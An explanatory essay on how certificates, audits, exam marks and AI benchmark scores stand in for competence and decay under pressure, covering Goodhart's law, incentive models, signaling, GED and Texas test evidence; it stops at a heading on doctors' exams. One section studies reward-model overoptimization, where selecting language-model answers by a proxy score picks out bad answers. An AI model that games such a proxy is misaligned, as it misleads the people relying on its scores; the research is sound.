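# Certificates, audits and benchmark scores as stand-ins for competence

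## What does it mean for a measure to replace the competence it certifies?

People often have to judge a competence they cannot see. A hospital hires a surgeon whom nobody there has watched operate, and a bank lends to a company whose books it did not keep. To judge what the surgeon or company can and will do in the situations that matter, they use a proxy, something observable that stands in for the competence. The proxy may be an exam mark, a financial ratio, a certificate or an audit. A certificate is an issuer's statement that a holder met a stated requirement at a stated time. An audit is an examination of an organisation or system against stated criteria, ending in a reported opinion. Substitution means that people act on the proxy and no longer check the competence.

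Developers, buyers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on similar proxies. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and can therefore answer questions or write code. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks with many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported opinion. A benchmark score plays roughly the same role for a model as an exam mark does for a job applicant. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) counts engineers, regulators and journalists among the people who depend on such scores.

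### An invented welding certificate

The following example and its figures are invented. Real welding qualifications generally require a candidate to weld a test piece, but the one here does not, which makes the gap between measure and competence easier to see.

A trade association near some shipyards awards a welding certificate based on a written exam about metals, gases and safety. Each year 200 people take the exam, and 130 of them can make a sound joint.

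At the start the exam is informative, even though it involves no welding, because nobody prepares for it specially and the people who know the answers mostly picked them up in a workshop. Of the 100 candidates who pass, 90 weld soundly, compared with 40 of the 100 who fail. A yard that hired at random from all the candidates would get a sound welder 65% of the time, while a yard that hired only certificate holders would get one 90% of the time.

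Then the exam becomes a target. The yards announce that they will hire only certificate holders, at a higher wage, and a school opens that sells a two-week course on past papers. Now 180 of the 200 candidates pass. As before, 130 of the 200 weld soundly, but only 120 of the 180 holders do, or about 67%. Choosing a certificate holder used to raise a yard's chance of hiring a sound welder by 25 percentage points, and now raises it by about 2.

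The yards can still find this out, because each has a foreman who gives new hires a morning's trial, cuts open their welds and sends the bad welders home. In the last stage, the yards drop the trial because it takes a morning and the applicant already has a certificate. After that, nobody compares certificates with welds, so nobody can notice how poor the match has become.

A measure can lose information without people ceasing to check it, or the reverse. A yard that dropped its trials in the early years would have relied on an unchecked measure that happened to be good. During the boom in exam courses, a yard that still ran trials would have complained about the certificate but continued to hire well.

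Accounting researchers call something close to the last stage "surrogation". Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, define it as the tendency of managers to lose sight of what a performance measure represents and to act as though the measure were the thing itself. *Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments in which the tendency was weaker when managers were paid on several measures of the same goal. But pay does not seem to be necessary. The study *Surrogation* found that the mere presence of a measure was enough, and offers evidence that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. If that carries over to the shipyards, the foremen could stop looking at welds without anyone rewarding them for it. This is a guess, though, because the research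 concerns managers and the goals of their own firm, and an employer who reads an outsider's certificate is in a different position.

### Why anyone accepts a proxy

The shipyards had good reasons to want a certificate for welders. A foreman has to watch someone for weeks to learn how they weld overhead, in wind, on a bad day. The surest tests of a joint involve cutting or bending it, which ruins it. Waiting to see whether the hull holds at sea is dangerous.

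Direct observation can also be expensive and still leave the observer unsure. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, describes an American contract under which five anthropologists were to spend five years studying one city's school system to evaluate a new programme. He doubted that they could tell which of the things they saw were due to the programme, because they had arrived after it began, had no experience of any other American school system, and were not scheduled to study a comparable one. The funders might well have learned more from a dull standard test given to everyone in the same way before and after the programme. A proxy should therefore be compared with the judgement people would actually make without it, which is often hurried.

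### Three faults that people confuse

When someone complains that a certificate "means nothing", the complaint may refer to any of three faults, and the cures differ.

The measure may be noisy. If the welding exam has only ten questions, drawn from a large pool, a candidate who passes on Monday might fail on Thursday. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between candidates rather than chance. If a score X is the sum of a stable part T and a chance error E, reliability is Var(T)/Var(X). For example, if the scores have a variance of 100, of which 80 comes from stable differences, the reliability is 0.8. A longer exam is more reliable because chance errors tend to cancel out.

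A measure may also capture the wrong thing. An exam could rank the same candidates in the same order every time but mostly reflect how well they read. A longer version would only measure reading more precisely. Campbell takes this distinction between "variable error" and "constant error" from the older psychology of perception, and he complains that most economists of his day treated the figures available to them as perfect.

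Or the measure may have been sound until people depended on it. In the early years of the welding certificate, passing the exam did indicate that someone could weld, but only as long as nobody crammed for it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, says the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A study of the exam in its first years would have correctly found that it worked, but that finding would not have protected the yards later.

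Each fault needs its own check. An examiner can detect noise by having the same people sit the exam twice, and can find out whether the exam measures the wrong thing by comparing marks with the quality of candidates' welds once. The examiner has to repeat that comparison after the stakes have gone up to detect decay, but by then the yards in the example have stopped producing the data.

### Validity, and two threats to it

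Construct validity, a term from the psychology of testing, is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named after. In the definition by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl that Branford and Kraft quote, the question arises whenever someone reads a test as a measure of a quality that is not "operationally defined". Length can be measured with a ruler, but a shipyard and a maker of bicycle frames may mean different things by welding skill. Until someone defines the skill for a given purpose, there is nothing definite to check a welding exam against.

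Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later performance outside the test. The usual measure is a correlation, here between exam results and the quality of joints on the job. This correlation cannot exceed the square root of the exam's reliability, so an exam with a reliability of 0.8 can reach about 0.89 at most, however good its questions are. In the invented figures, the correlation between passing and welding soundly drops from 0.52 to 0.10 once the courses open.

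A test can have one kind of validity without much of the other. The early exam had decent predictive validity but rather poor construct validity, because it picked up time spent in a workshop, which happened to give people both a knowledge of gases and a steady hand. A prediction that relies on a by-product like this knowledge is vulnerable, because people will acquire the by-product without the skill if they find a way.

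Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked on educational testing, divided the threats to construct validity into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means that a test omits part of the property it is meant to measure. The welding exam omits nearly all of a welder's practical skill, such as holding the torch at a constant distance or noticing that the molten metal is too hot. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something unrelated to the property affects scores. A welder who reads the exam's language slowly will lose marks and one with a talent for multiple choice will gain them, however well either can weld. A school can therefore stop teaching the omitted skills without lowering its students' marks, and can raise those marks by teaching multiple-choice technique for two weeks.

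### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Three writers usually get the credit for the idea that measures decay under use. They made different claims, on different evidence.

Goodhart's law began as a remark about the money supply by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets to control inflation, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart concedes that the oil shock and inflation of those years would have disturbed them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. So he told a conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure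 is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to mention the law. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation but no deeper analysis.

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it should monitor. The second claim goes beyond Goodhart's law. In the shipyard example, trade schools would cut workshop hours to make room for past papers, and fewer than 130 of the 200 candidates would be able to weld.

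Campbell's clearest case is a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and their fees depended on the children's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items from the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, they replied that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose this value and distort the teaching once higher scores become the goal of teaching.

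Campbell also compared votes with census counts in Chicago. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. He thought they were right to, because votes decided jobs and money, while hardly anyone used the census for political decisions. This was his impression of a single city, and he called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal".

The most quoted version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in Strathern (1997), a paper adapted from a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, and rewords a line by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. In *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), Hoskin had written that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and credited the idea to Goodhart. Strathern's subject was British universities, and one of her examples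 was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful for telling students apart as more of them expect to get one, even if no one cheats.

The famous wording is also the strongest. Hoskin and Strathern wrote as if the change were complete and certain, whereas Goodhart said "tend to" and Campbell described corruption that increases with use. Nothing in the evidence that Goodhart or Campbell offered supports the stronger version. Campbell even named indicators that seemed to him relatively immune, the census and the American cost-of-living index, and wanted researchers to study why. The graded version is better to carry into other fields because it leaves open how much of its value a given measure has lost, which then has to be investigated. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several failures that now go by the name "Goodhart's law".

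### Audits that examine the paperwork

An auditor may examine the procedures meant to produce good work without examining the work itself. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, saw formal checking spread in Britain in the 1980s and early 1990s from company accounts to teaching, medicine and the environment, and eventually to audits of auditing systems. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that much of this checking could reassure outsiders without establishing how well anyone performed. *Audit Culture Revisited* (Shore and Wright, 2015) quotes his phrase for such exercises, "rituals of verification", and summarises the side effects he saw: organisations reshape themselves to be auditable, staff focus on whatever counts in the audit, and trust in professional judgement declines.

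Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997) gives an example from universities, where the academic audits of the time dealt less with the education of students than with the institution's provision for educating them. In *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000), Strathern remarks that an audit seems to test how productive academics are, but everyone involved knows that it tests how amenable they are to audit.

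These are interpretations by people who knew the institutions from the inside, and they do not establish how often an audit passes bad work. A check on provision can still be useful, since a university without a library probably does teach worse. But readers can mistake an opinion about provision for an opinion about performance. Suppose an auditor visited one of the invented shipyards, confirmed that every welder on the roster held a current certificate, and signed a clean report. The report would be accurate, but a shipowner who read it as a finding about the welds would be mistaken.

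## Why does a measure come apart from the competence once rewards depend on it?

The hypothetical welding exam lost most of its value when a school began to sell courses on past papers. But a score can overstate competence even when every candidate is honest and nobody prepares, because the employer picks the highest scorers. Five mechanisms matter most, and they often operate together. Their effects range from making the selected candidates look somewhat better than they are to leaving the employer with worse people than a random draw would have.

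### Picking top scorers also picks luck

Suppose the stable part of an exam score S is a candidate's competence C, and the rest is luck E, such as a good night's sleep or a favorable choice of questions. The exam's reliability r is then Var(C)/Var(S). An employer who hires the top 1% of scorers will mostly hire people who are both competent and lucky.

If C and E both follow the normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and errors average zero, the expected competence of someone with score s is

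E[C | S = s] = μ + r(s − μ),

where μ is the average score. Take r = 0.7. The top 1% of scorers lie on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, but their competence lies only 0.7 × 2.67, or about 1.87, of the same units above it. The other 0.8 is luck. If the employer set these people a second exam, their average would drop to about 1.87, although nobody had become worse at anything.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this "regressional" Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the easiest kind to deal with. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, suggests that one can "just use Bayes", which here means using the formula to discount each score.

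This correction works because the discount never changes the order of the candidates, as long as the exam is equally reliable for everyone. The top 10% of scorers average 1.23 units of competence above the mean, and the top 1% average 1.87. If luck is the only source of error, it still makes sense to prefer the top scorers, while expecting less of them than their scores suggest.

Selection can also make a sound exam look ineffective. Among all candidates in this example, the correlation between score and competence is about 0.84. Among the top 1% of scorers it is only about 0.43, because their scores barely differ. An employer that compared its staff's exam scores with their work would find a weak relation, even if the exam worked as well as before.

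### Effort goes where the reward is

So far the candidates have not changed their behaviour in response to the exam. Economists study such responses with principal-agent models, in which an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) whose effort the employer cannot fully see. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extended these models to workers with several tasks. One of its examples was the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

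Suppose a teacher puts effort a₁ into tested skills and a₂ into untested ones. The value to the pupils is a₁ + a₂, and the cost to the teacher is (a₁² + a₂²)/2. The school can measure only a₁, and pays a bonus of b for each unit. The teacher does best by choosing a₁ = b and a₂ = 0. The surplus (value minus cost) is then b − b²/2, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at b = 1. If the school could measure and reward both kinds of effort, it would get a₁ = a₂ = 1 and a surplus of 1, twice the most it can get by rewarding test scores alone.

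The same reasoning covers any number of tasks. Let the vector v list what a unit of each kind of effort is worth, let m list how much each unit adds to the measure, and keep the cost at half the sum of the squared efforts. A worker who earns b per unit of the measure chooses the efforts b·m. The surplus is b(v·m) − b²|m|²/2, and the best b is (v·m)/|m|², which yields (v·m)²/(2|m|²). With full information the surplus would be |v|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives

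share of the attainable surplus = (v·m)²/(|v|²|m|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between value and measure. In the teacher's case the angle is 45 degrees and the share is 0.5. At 30 degrees it would be 0.75, and at 90 degrees the measure would be useless as a basis for pay.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. Distortion is expressed as the angle between two vectors, one for how an agent's actions affect the measure and one for how they affect the organization's objective. Risk comes from noise in the measure.

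Past data may not reveal the angle. Suppose that before the bonus, every teacher split their effort equally between the two kinds of skill, and keen teachers put in more effort than lazy ones. The correlation between test scores and value would have been 1, but the school would still lose half the attainable surplus once it paid for scores.

In this first example, a poor bonus is better than none, because a teacher without one makes no effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that assumption too pessimistic. In their main model, people willingly work up to some limit for a fixed wage and do not mind how they divide the time. Suppose a teacher will work eight hours for a fixed wage, and that teaching tested skills and teaching writing are each worth the square root of the hours spent on them. The school asks for four hours of each, so the total value is 2 + 2 = 4. If the school then adds a bonus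 for tested skills, every hour spent on writing reduces the bonus the teacher could earn. The teacher therefore moves all eight hours to tested skills and works a ninth to earn more. Hours on tested skills rise from 4 to 9, but the total value falls to 3 + 0 = 3. A real teacher who cared about writing would not abandon it completely, so the fall would probably be smaller.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if an unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage, even for a worker who does not mind risk. They think this could explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Homeowners cannot easily measure care or courtesy, and a builder in a hurry would skimp on both. Commercial clients can specify and monitor quality more easily, and their contracts often do reward finishing on time. This pattern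 fits the theory but does not prove it. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that homeowners also change their plans often, which would void a deadline anyway.

### Reporting the best of several attempts

An outsider often sees only the results that a candidate chooses to show. Suppose a candidate can take a test ten times and report only the best mark, and each mark is the candidate's ability plus independent, normally distributed noise. If Φ(x) is the chance that a single mark falls below a level x, measured in standard deviations of the noise above the candidate's ability, then the chance that all n marks fall below it is Φ(x)ⁿ. For n = 10, the expected best mark is about 1.54 standard deviations above the candidate's ability. If that ability is worth 60 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the reported mark will average 67.7.

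The first few repeats bring most of the gain. The best of two attempts adds 0.56 standard deviations, and the best of a hundred adds 2.51. Ten attempts can be enough to reverse a ranking. A rival whose ability is worth 65 points, and who takes the test once, will lose about two times in three to the weaker candidate who takes it ten times and keeps the best score.

This is selection on luck again, but the reader has less information to correct for it. An employer who hires the top 1% knows how strict the selection was and can discount the scores. Someone who sees a single mark of 68 cannot tell whether it was the candidate's only attempt. If the candidate published all ten marks, the reader could average them, and the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

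This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. An AI developer that tests several private versions of a model and publishes the best score benefits in the same way, and a company that sounds out several auditors before choosing one might too. When the attempts differ in quality, as versions of a model may, the best score reflects some real merit as well as luck.

### When everyone can afford the certificate

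A certificate can be informative even if the training behind it teaches nothing, as long as less able people find it harder to get. Spence (1973) made this point in *Job Market Signaling* with a model of two groups of workers. Workers in one group each produce 1 unit for an employer, and workers in the other each produce 2. The employer cannot tell them apart before hiring, but can see each worker's level of education, y. Education adds nothing to anyone's output, and it costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2, counting time and strain as well as money.

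Suppose the employer pays 2 to people with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would net 2 − y* with the certificate, so they don't enrol if that is less than 1. More productive workers would net 2 − y*/2, so they enrol if that is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. At y* = 1.5, for example, a less productive worker would net 0.5 with the certificate and a more productive worker 1.25, while either would net 1 without it. Only the more productive workers get the certificate, so experience confirms the employer's belief that certificate holders are more productive.

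Now let education cost a₁y for the less productive group and a₂y for the other. A requirement y* separates the groups only if 1/a₁ < y* < 1/a₂. If a new teaching method halves everyone's costs, the old requirement of 1.5 fails, because a less productive worker now nets 1.25 by enrolling. The employer can restore the sorting by doubling the requirement to 3, since the workable range is now 2 to 4. But if the two groups' costs become equal, no requirement can separate them, and a cramming school may have this effect.

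A useless certificate can also survive. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and a school sells the certificate to anyone at a total cost of 0.3. Everyone buys it. Employers notice that holders now produce 1.5 on average and cut the wage to 1.5. If they still assume that a person without the certificate belongs to the less productive group, that person earns 1, while a holder nets 1.2. Everyone therefore keeps buying, and employers never see an applicant without a certificate who could prove the assumption wrong. Each person is 0.3 worse off than if the certificate did not exist. Spence concluded that stable job requirements may convey no information. This can happen even without substitution, since the requirement persists in his model although employers check every worker's output after hiring.

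### When the old relation no longer holds

People usually learn how a measure relates to competence from ordinary cases, and then use the measure to look for extraordinary ones. Suppose x hours of practice on past papers add x − x²/20 units of competence. Among candidates who practise for up to two hours, the relation is almost a straight line, and two hours add 1.8 units. An examiner who extends that line would expect twenty hours to add about 20 units, but they add none.

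Manheim and Garrabrant call this "extremal" Goodhart and distinguish two versions. In the first, as in the practice example, the examiner has fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range. In the second, the conditions themselves change beyond some point. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for, so the link between its readings and damage no longer holds.

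Their other two categories concern people's actions. "Causal" Goodhart occurs when the person using the measure changes the system that produced the relation. For example, a teacher who drills general test technique can raise marks on two tests and thereby weaken the correlation between them. "Adversarial" Goodhart occurs when other people respond to serve their own aims, which covers much of what cramming schools and teachers on a bonus do. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story from colonial India, perhaps a legend, in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

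AI research shows how an extremal failure can develop. Developers often tune a language model towards answers that people prefer. Asking people about every answer would be expensive, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, and use its score as a proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a system produces one of three answers. A good answer and a mediocre one each appear 49% of the time, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. A bad answer, with an acceptability of 0.4, appears 2% of the time. The reward model also responds to an irrelevant feature that is strong in the bad answer, so it scores the good answer 0.62, the mediocre one 0.48 and the bad one 0.64.

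Across ordinary output the proxy looks good, with a correlation of about 0.88 with true acceptability. Suppose the system now writes several drafts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Simple arithmetic gives these averages:

| Number of drafts | Chance that the bad answer is among them | Proxy score of the chosen draft | True acceptability of the chosen draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
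| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Selecting answers by a proxy score helps at first, because it mostly removes mediocre ones. As selection gets stronger, it picks out the rare bad answers that score highly, and the result becomes worse than a random draft even though the proxy score has kept rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar curve in real language models of the GPT-3 series. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let one large reward model stand in for the humans and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then tuned language models, or picked the best of n answers, using only the smaller models' scores. The gold score first rose and then fell. For picking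 the best of n, they found

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original output. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). They settled on this formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted well.

Gao and colleagues point out that if normally distributed luck were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy, only more slowly. The gold score fell, so either the errors followed a different distribution or another mechanism was at work. The experiment is limited because the "gold" judge was a model rather than a person.

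Later work found the curve in other settings but also showed that it is not inevitable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same decline under methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that an imperfect proxy can produce curves of different shapes. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The paper cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can improve steadily, decline at once, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions. The size of the errors therefore matters less than which answers they favour. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that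 an error can do damage even if no bad answer gets the top score, because a middling score for a bad answer may be enough to stall a model's progress near it.

### How bad can it get?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as the goal plus an independent error. They keep only the top fraction of candidates by the measure and study how the measure and the goal correlate within that group. The correlation depends on how often very large errors occur.

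When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that the correlation stays positive and fades extremely slowly. If errors instead follow a power law, huge ones are much more common and the correlation can turn negative. For example, suppose that errors larger than any given size x exceed it by x/3 on average. A candidate with a competence of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to reach a pass mark of 10, and those who pass exceed the mark by 3 on average, for an average score of 13. A candidate with no competence needs an error of at least 10, and those who pass score 13.3 on average. Few people of either kind pass, but among those who do, the incompetent have the higher average score.

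For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all candidates. By this rule, an employer whose measure has a correlation of 0.9 should select no fewer than roughly half the candidates. Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that the goal has an upper limit. In one of their examples where the goal also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the error's, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million. When very large values of the goal are sufficiently more common than very large errors, the measure remains excellent however strict the selection, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls "benign".

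An ordinary exam is probably one of the milder cases, because marking out of 100 limits how wrong a score can be, whereas counts of citations or clicks have no upper limit.

Independence between the error and the goal also limits the damage. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model with a capped goal and power-law errors, extreme selection ends up no better or worse than choosing at random. For selection to do serious harm, large errors must be most common where the goal is lowest, and they prove that the outcome can then become arbitrarily bad. This may well describe cheating, since people who cannot weld have the most to gain from finding a flaw in a welding exam. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a later paper, treats the problem formally without assuming independence.

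### When a target raises competence

Many targets work. People who must pass a driving test, for example, take lessons and learn to drive. Even in the first teacher example, a bonus on half the job raised the surplus from 0 to 0.5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model yields a condition for this. Suppose each extra hour on the measured task leads a worker to give up k hours on the unmeasured one, and an hour is worth v₁ on the first and v₂ on the second. The target raises the total value if

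v₁ > k·v₂.

Suppose an hour of unmeasured work is worth twice an hour of measured work, and each extra measured hour takes k hours from unmeasured work. If k is 0.25, each extra measured hour gains 1 unit of value and loses 0.5, so the target helps. If k is 0.75, it gains 1 and loses 1.5, so the target does harm. The value of k can also be negative, when effort on one task makes the other easier. If practising for a test makes pupils fluent readers, for example, their teacher may find it easier to teach them to write, which would strengthen the case for rewarding test scores.

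The value v₁ depends on how people raise their scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating. For that method, v₁ is zero, and no value of k above zero could make it worthwhile. A target therefore raises competence when the easiest way to score higher builds more competence than it displaces.

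The table of drafts suggests that the amount of pressure on a measure also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an agent pursuing a proxy that carries little information about the true aim can still improve on present performance, if the agent is constrained enough. The proof shows that such a proxy and limit exist, but an examiner would still have to find them.

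A certificate may also become less informative because the target succeeds and most people gain the skill. Spence noted that if education is productive enough relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it, and it may stop distinguishing between people. If the invented welding school had really taught welding, nearly all 200 candidates might have passed and welded soundly. The foremen could then have learned little from the certificate about whom to choose, but they would have had no reason to complain. A rising pass rate alone doesn't show whether candidates have learned the trade or only how to pass the exam.

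## Do exams and diplomas still predict how well people perform?

To find out whether a score still reflects competence, researchers need separate evidence about the same people, such as wages, marks on a second test or the survival of their patients. They have collected it for an American school certificate, the state tests of Texas, medical licensing exams and the letters that freelance programmers send to employers. Of the four, the medical exams reflect competence best, though the evidence is rather thin.

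### The GED certificate

The General Educational Development (GED) test lets Americans who left high school early earn a credential in about seven hours. The American Council on Education introduced it in 1942 for returning soldiers, and in 2008 it accounted for 12% of the high-school credentials issued. *The GED* (Heckman, Humphries and Mader, 2010) reviews the research on whether holders are equivalent to graduates, as the credential implies.

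People with a GED, a high school equivalency certificate, do about as well on tests as high school graduates. Much of the evidence comes from a survey that has followed a national sample of Americans since 1979, when they were aged 14 to 21. The survey included a military aptitude test. Among people who never went to college, GED holders and graduates had nearly identical distributions of cognitive ability, while other dropouts scored clearly lower.

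GED holders earn less than high school graduates. They earn more per hour than other dropouts, by roughly 9% for men and 11% for women in the government wage data used in *Bias Corrected Estimates of GED Returns* (Heckman and LaFontaine, 2006). But after adjusting for ability and for who was employed, *Bias Corrected Estimates of GED Returns* found that male GED holders earned 1% less than other dropouts, while male high school graduates without college earned 3.6% more. For women, the figures were 1.7% more and 10.6% more. The exam apparently selects abler dropouts, who would have earned more anyway. People who obtained a GED between two interviews were already earning more than other dropouts at the first interview, and the certificate did not raise their pay further.

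A similar gap appears in further education. In 2008, 60% of GED test takers gave it as a reason for sitting the exam. But the GED Testing Service followed 1,000 randomly selected people who had passed and found that only 31% ever enrolled anywhere. Of those, 77% stayed for a single semester, so only about 7% of the whole group studied for longer.

Heckman and colleagues think the GED exam misses persistence and related traits such as reliability. A diploma requires years of attending class, about 1,080 hours a year, while the median GED candidate in 1989 had studied for 30 hours. To compare such traits, researchers built a measure from teenage behaviour, including petty crime, smoking and drinking. GED holders without college scored almost the same as other dropouts on it, and high school graduates did much better. The exam therefore leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, a flaw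 called construct underrepresentation, and a harder exam of the same kind would leave out the same traits.

Both halves of this argument have weaknesses. Teenage smoking is itself a proxy for persistence, and wages partly reflect what employers believe about a certificate. Those beliefs are a less plausible explanation for the low rate of college persistence.

Other economists have found benefits for some GED holders. Murnane, Willett and Tyler agree that the average holder does worse than a graduate, but report that holders who had very weak skills in tenth grade earned substantially more at 27 than similar dropouts. They may have learned more while preparing, or been more persistent to begin with. A study that compared people with equal scores in states with different pass marks estimated a 10–19% earnings benefit for white candidates near the pass mark. In Missouri, however, researchers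 found no effect on earnings for people who came close to the pass mark on their first attempt. Missouri let candidates combine their best marks from several sittings, and the number of candidates jumps at the pass mark in final scores but not in first-attempt scores. Whether someone near the pass mark earned the certificate therefore depended partly on their willingness to retake the exam.

Government statisticians also treated GED holders as equivalent to high school graduates in the Current Population Survey, which researchers were using to test that equivalence. When people decline to give their wages, the survey substitutes the wage of a similar respondent. Its categories did not separate GED holders from graduates, so it often gave a GED holder a graduate's wage. Heckman and LaFontaine found that this raised the apparent wage advantage of male GED holders over dropouts from 0.09 to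 0.14 on a logarithmic scale, or from about 9% to 15%.

### Two tests in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass the state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, to graduate. The results also affected teachers' and principals' evaluations, and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carried no rewards or penalties.

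A second test helps because schools have little reason to prepare for it. Suppose a gain on the state test has two parts:

gain on state test = growth in skill + gain specific to that test.

Scores on a state reading test can rise because pupils read better or because they have become familiar with the test's question formats. Better reading should also raise their scores on a national test, where familiarity with the state's formats helps much less. The gain on the national test is therefore an estimate of how much of the state gain comes from better reading, and subtracting it from the state gain gives an estimate of how much comes from familiarity with the formats.

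Klein and colleagues measured gains in standard deviations of pupils' scores. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders in Texas gained 0.13 in reading on the national test and 0.31 on the state test. If the two tests cover the same skills, 0.18 of the 0.31, or more than half, was specific to the state test. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the state test, up to 0.49, but only 0.15 on the national one. The gap between black and white pupils shrank on the state test but widened slightly on the national test.

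The subtraction depends on the two tests covering much the same material, and Klein and colleagues did not compare their content in detail. Pupils may also try less hard when nothing is at stake, which would lower their scores every year but distort the gain only if their effort changed over time. Klein and colleagues did not establish the cause of the discrepancy, but they suspected narrow preparation because the state published its questions after each sitting and wrote very similar ones for the next.

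Some of the progress was real. Texas fourth graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 in mathematics on the national test from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than pupils nationwide but much less than on the state test over a similar period. This helps resolve a dispute that Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes. Another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein worked, had just praised Texas for its results on the national test. Klein and colleagues replied that the two teams had asked different questions. A state can do well on the national test and still have inflated gains on its own test.

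Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. They correlated the results both across individual pupils and across school averages.

| Tests compared | Correlation across pupils | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics and practical science, neither set by the state | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| State mathematics and open-ended mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
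| State mathematics and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Pupils with high state scores tended to do well on the other tests, so the state test still separated stronger pupils from weaker ones. But a school's average on the state test was almost unrelated to its average on the others. This is roughly what one would expect if some schools drilled their pupils for the state test much more than others did. With only 20 schools, chance could shift a correlation near zero by about 0.4 in either direction, and the schools were not a representative sample. Even so, the school-level correlation was far below 0.71.

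In *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, Haney compares results on Texas's exit exam with results on a college readiness test. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of pupils who passed all parts of the exit exam rose by 20%, while the share who passed all parts of the college readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. A change in who took the college readiness test could explain some of that fall.

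### Doctors' exams and their patients

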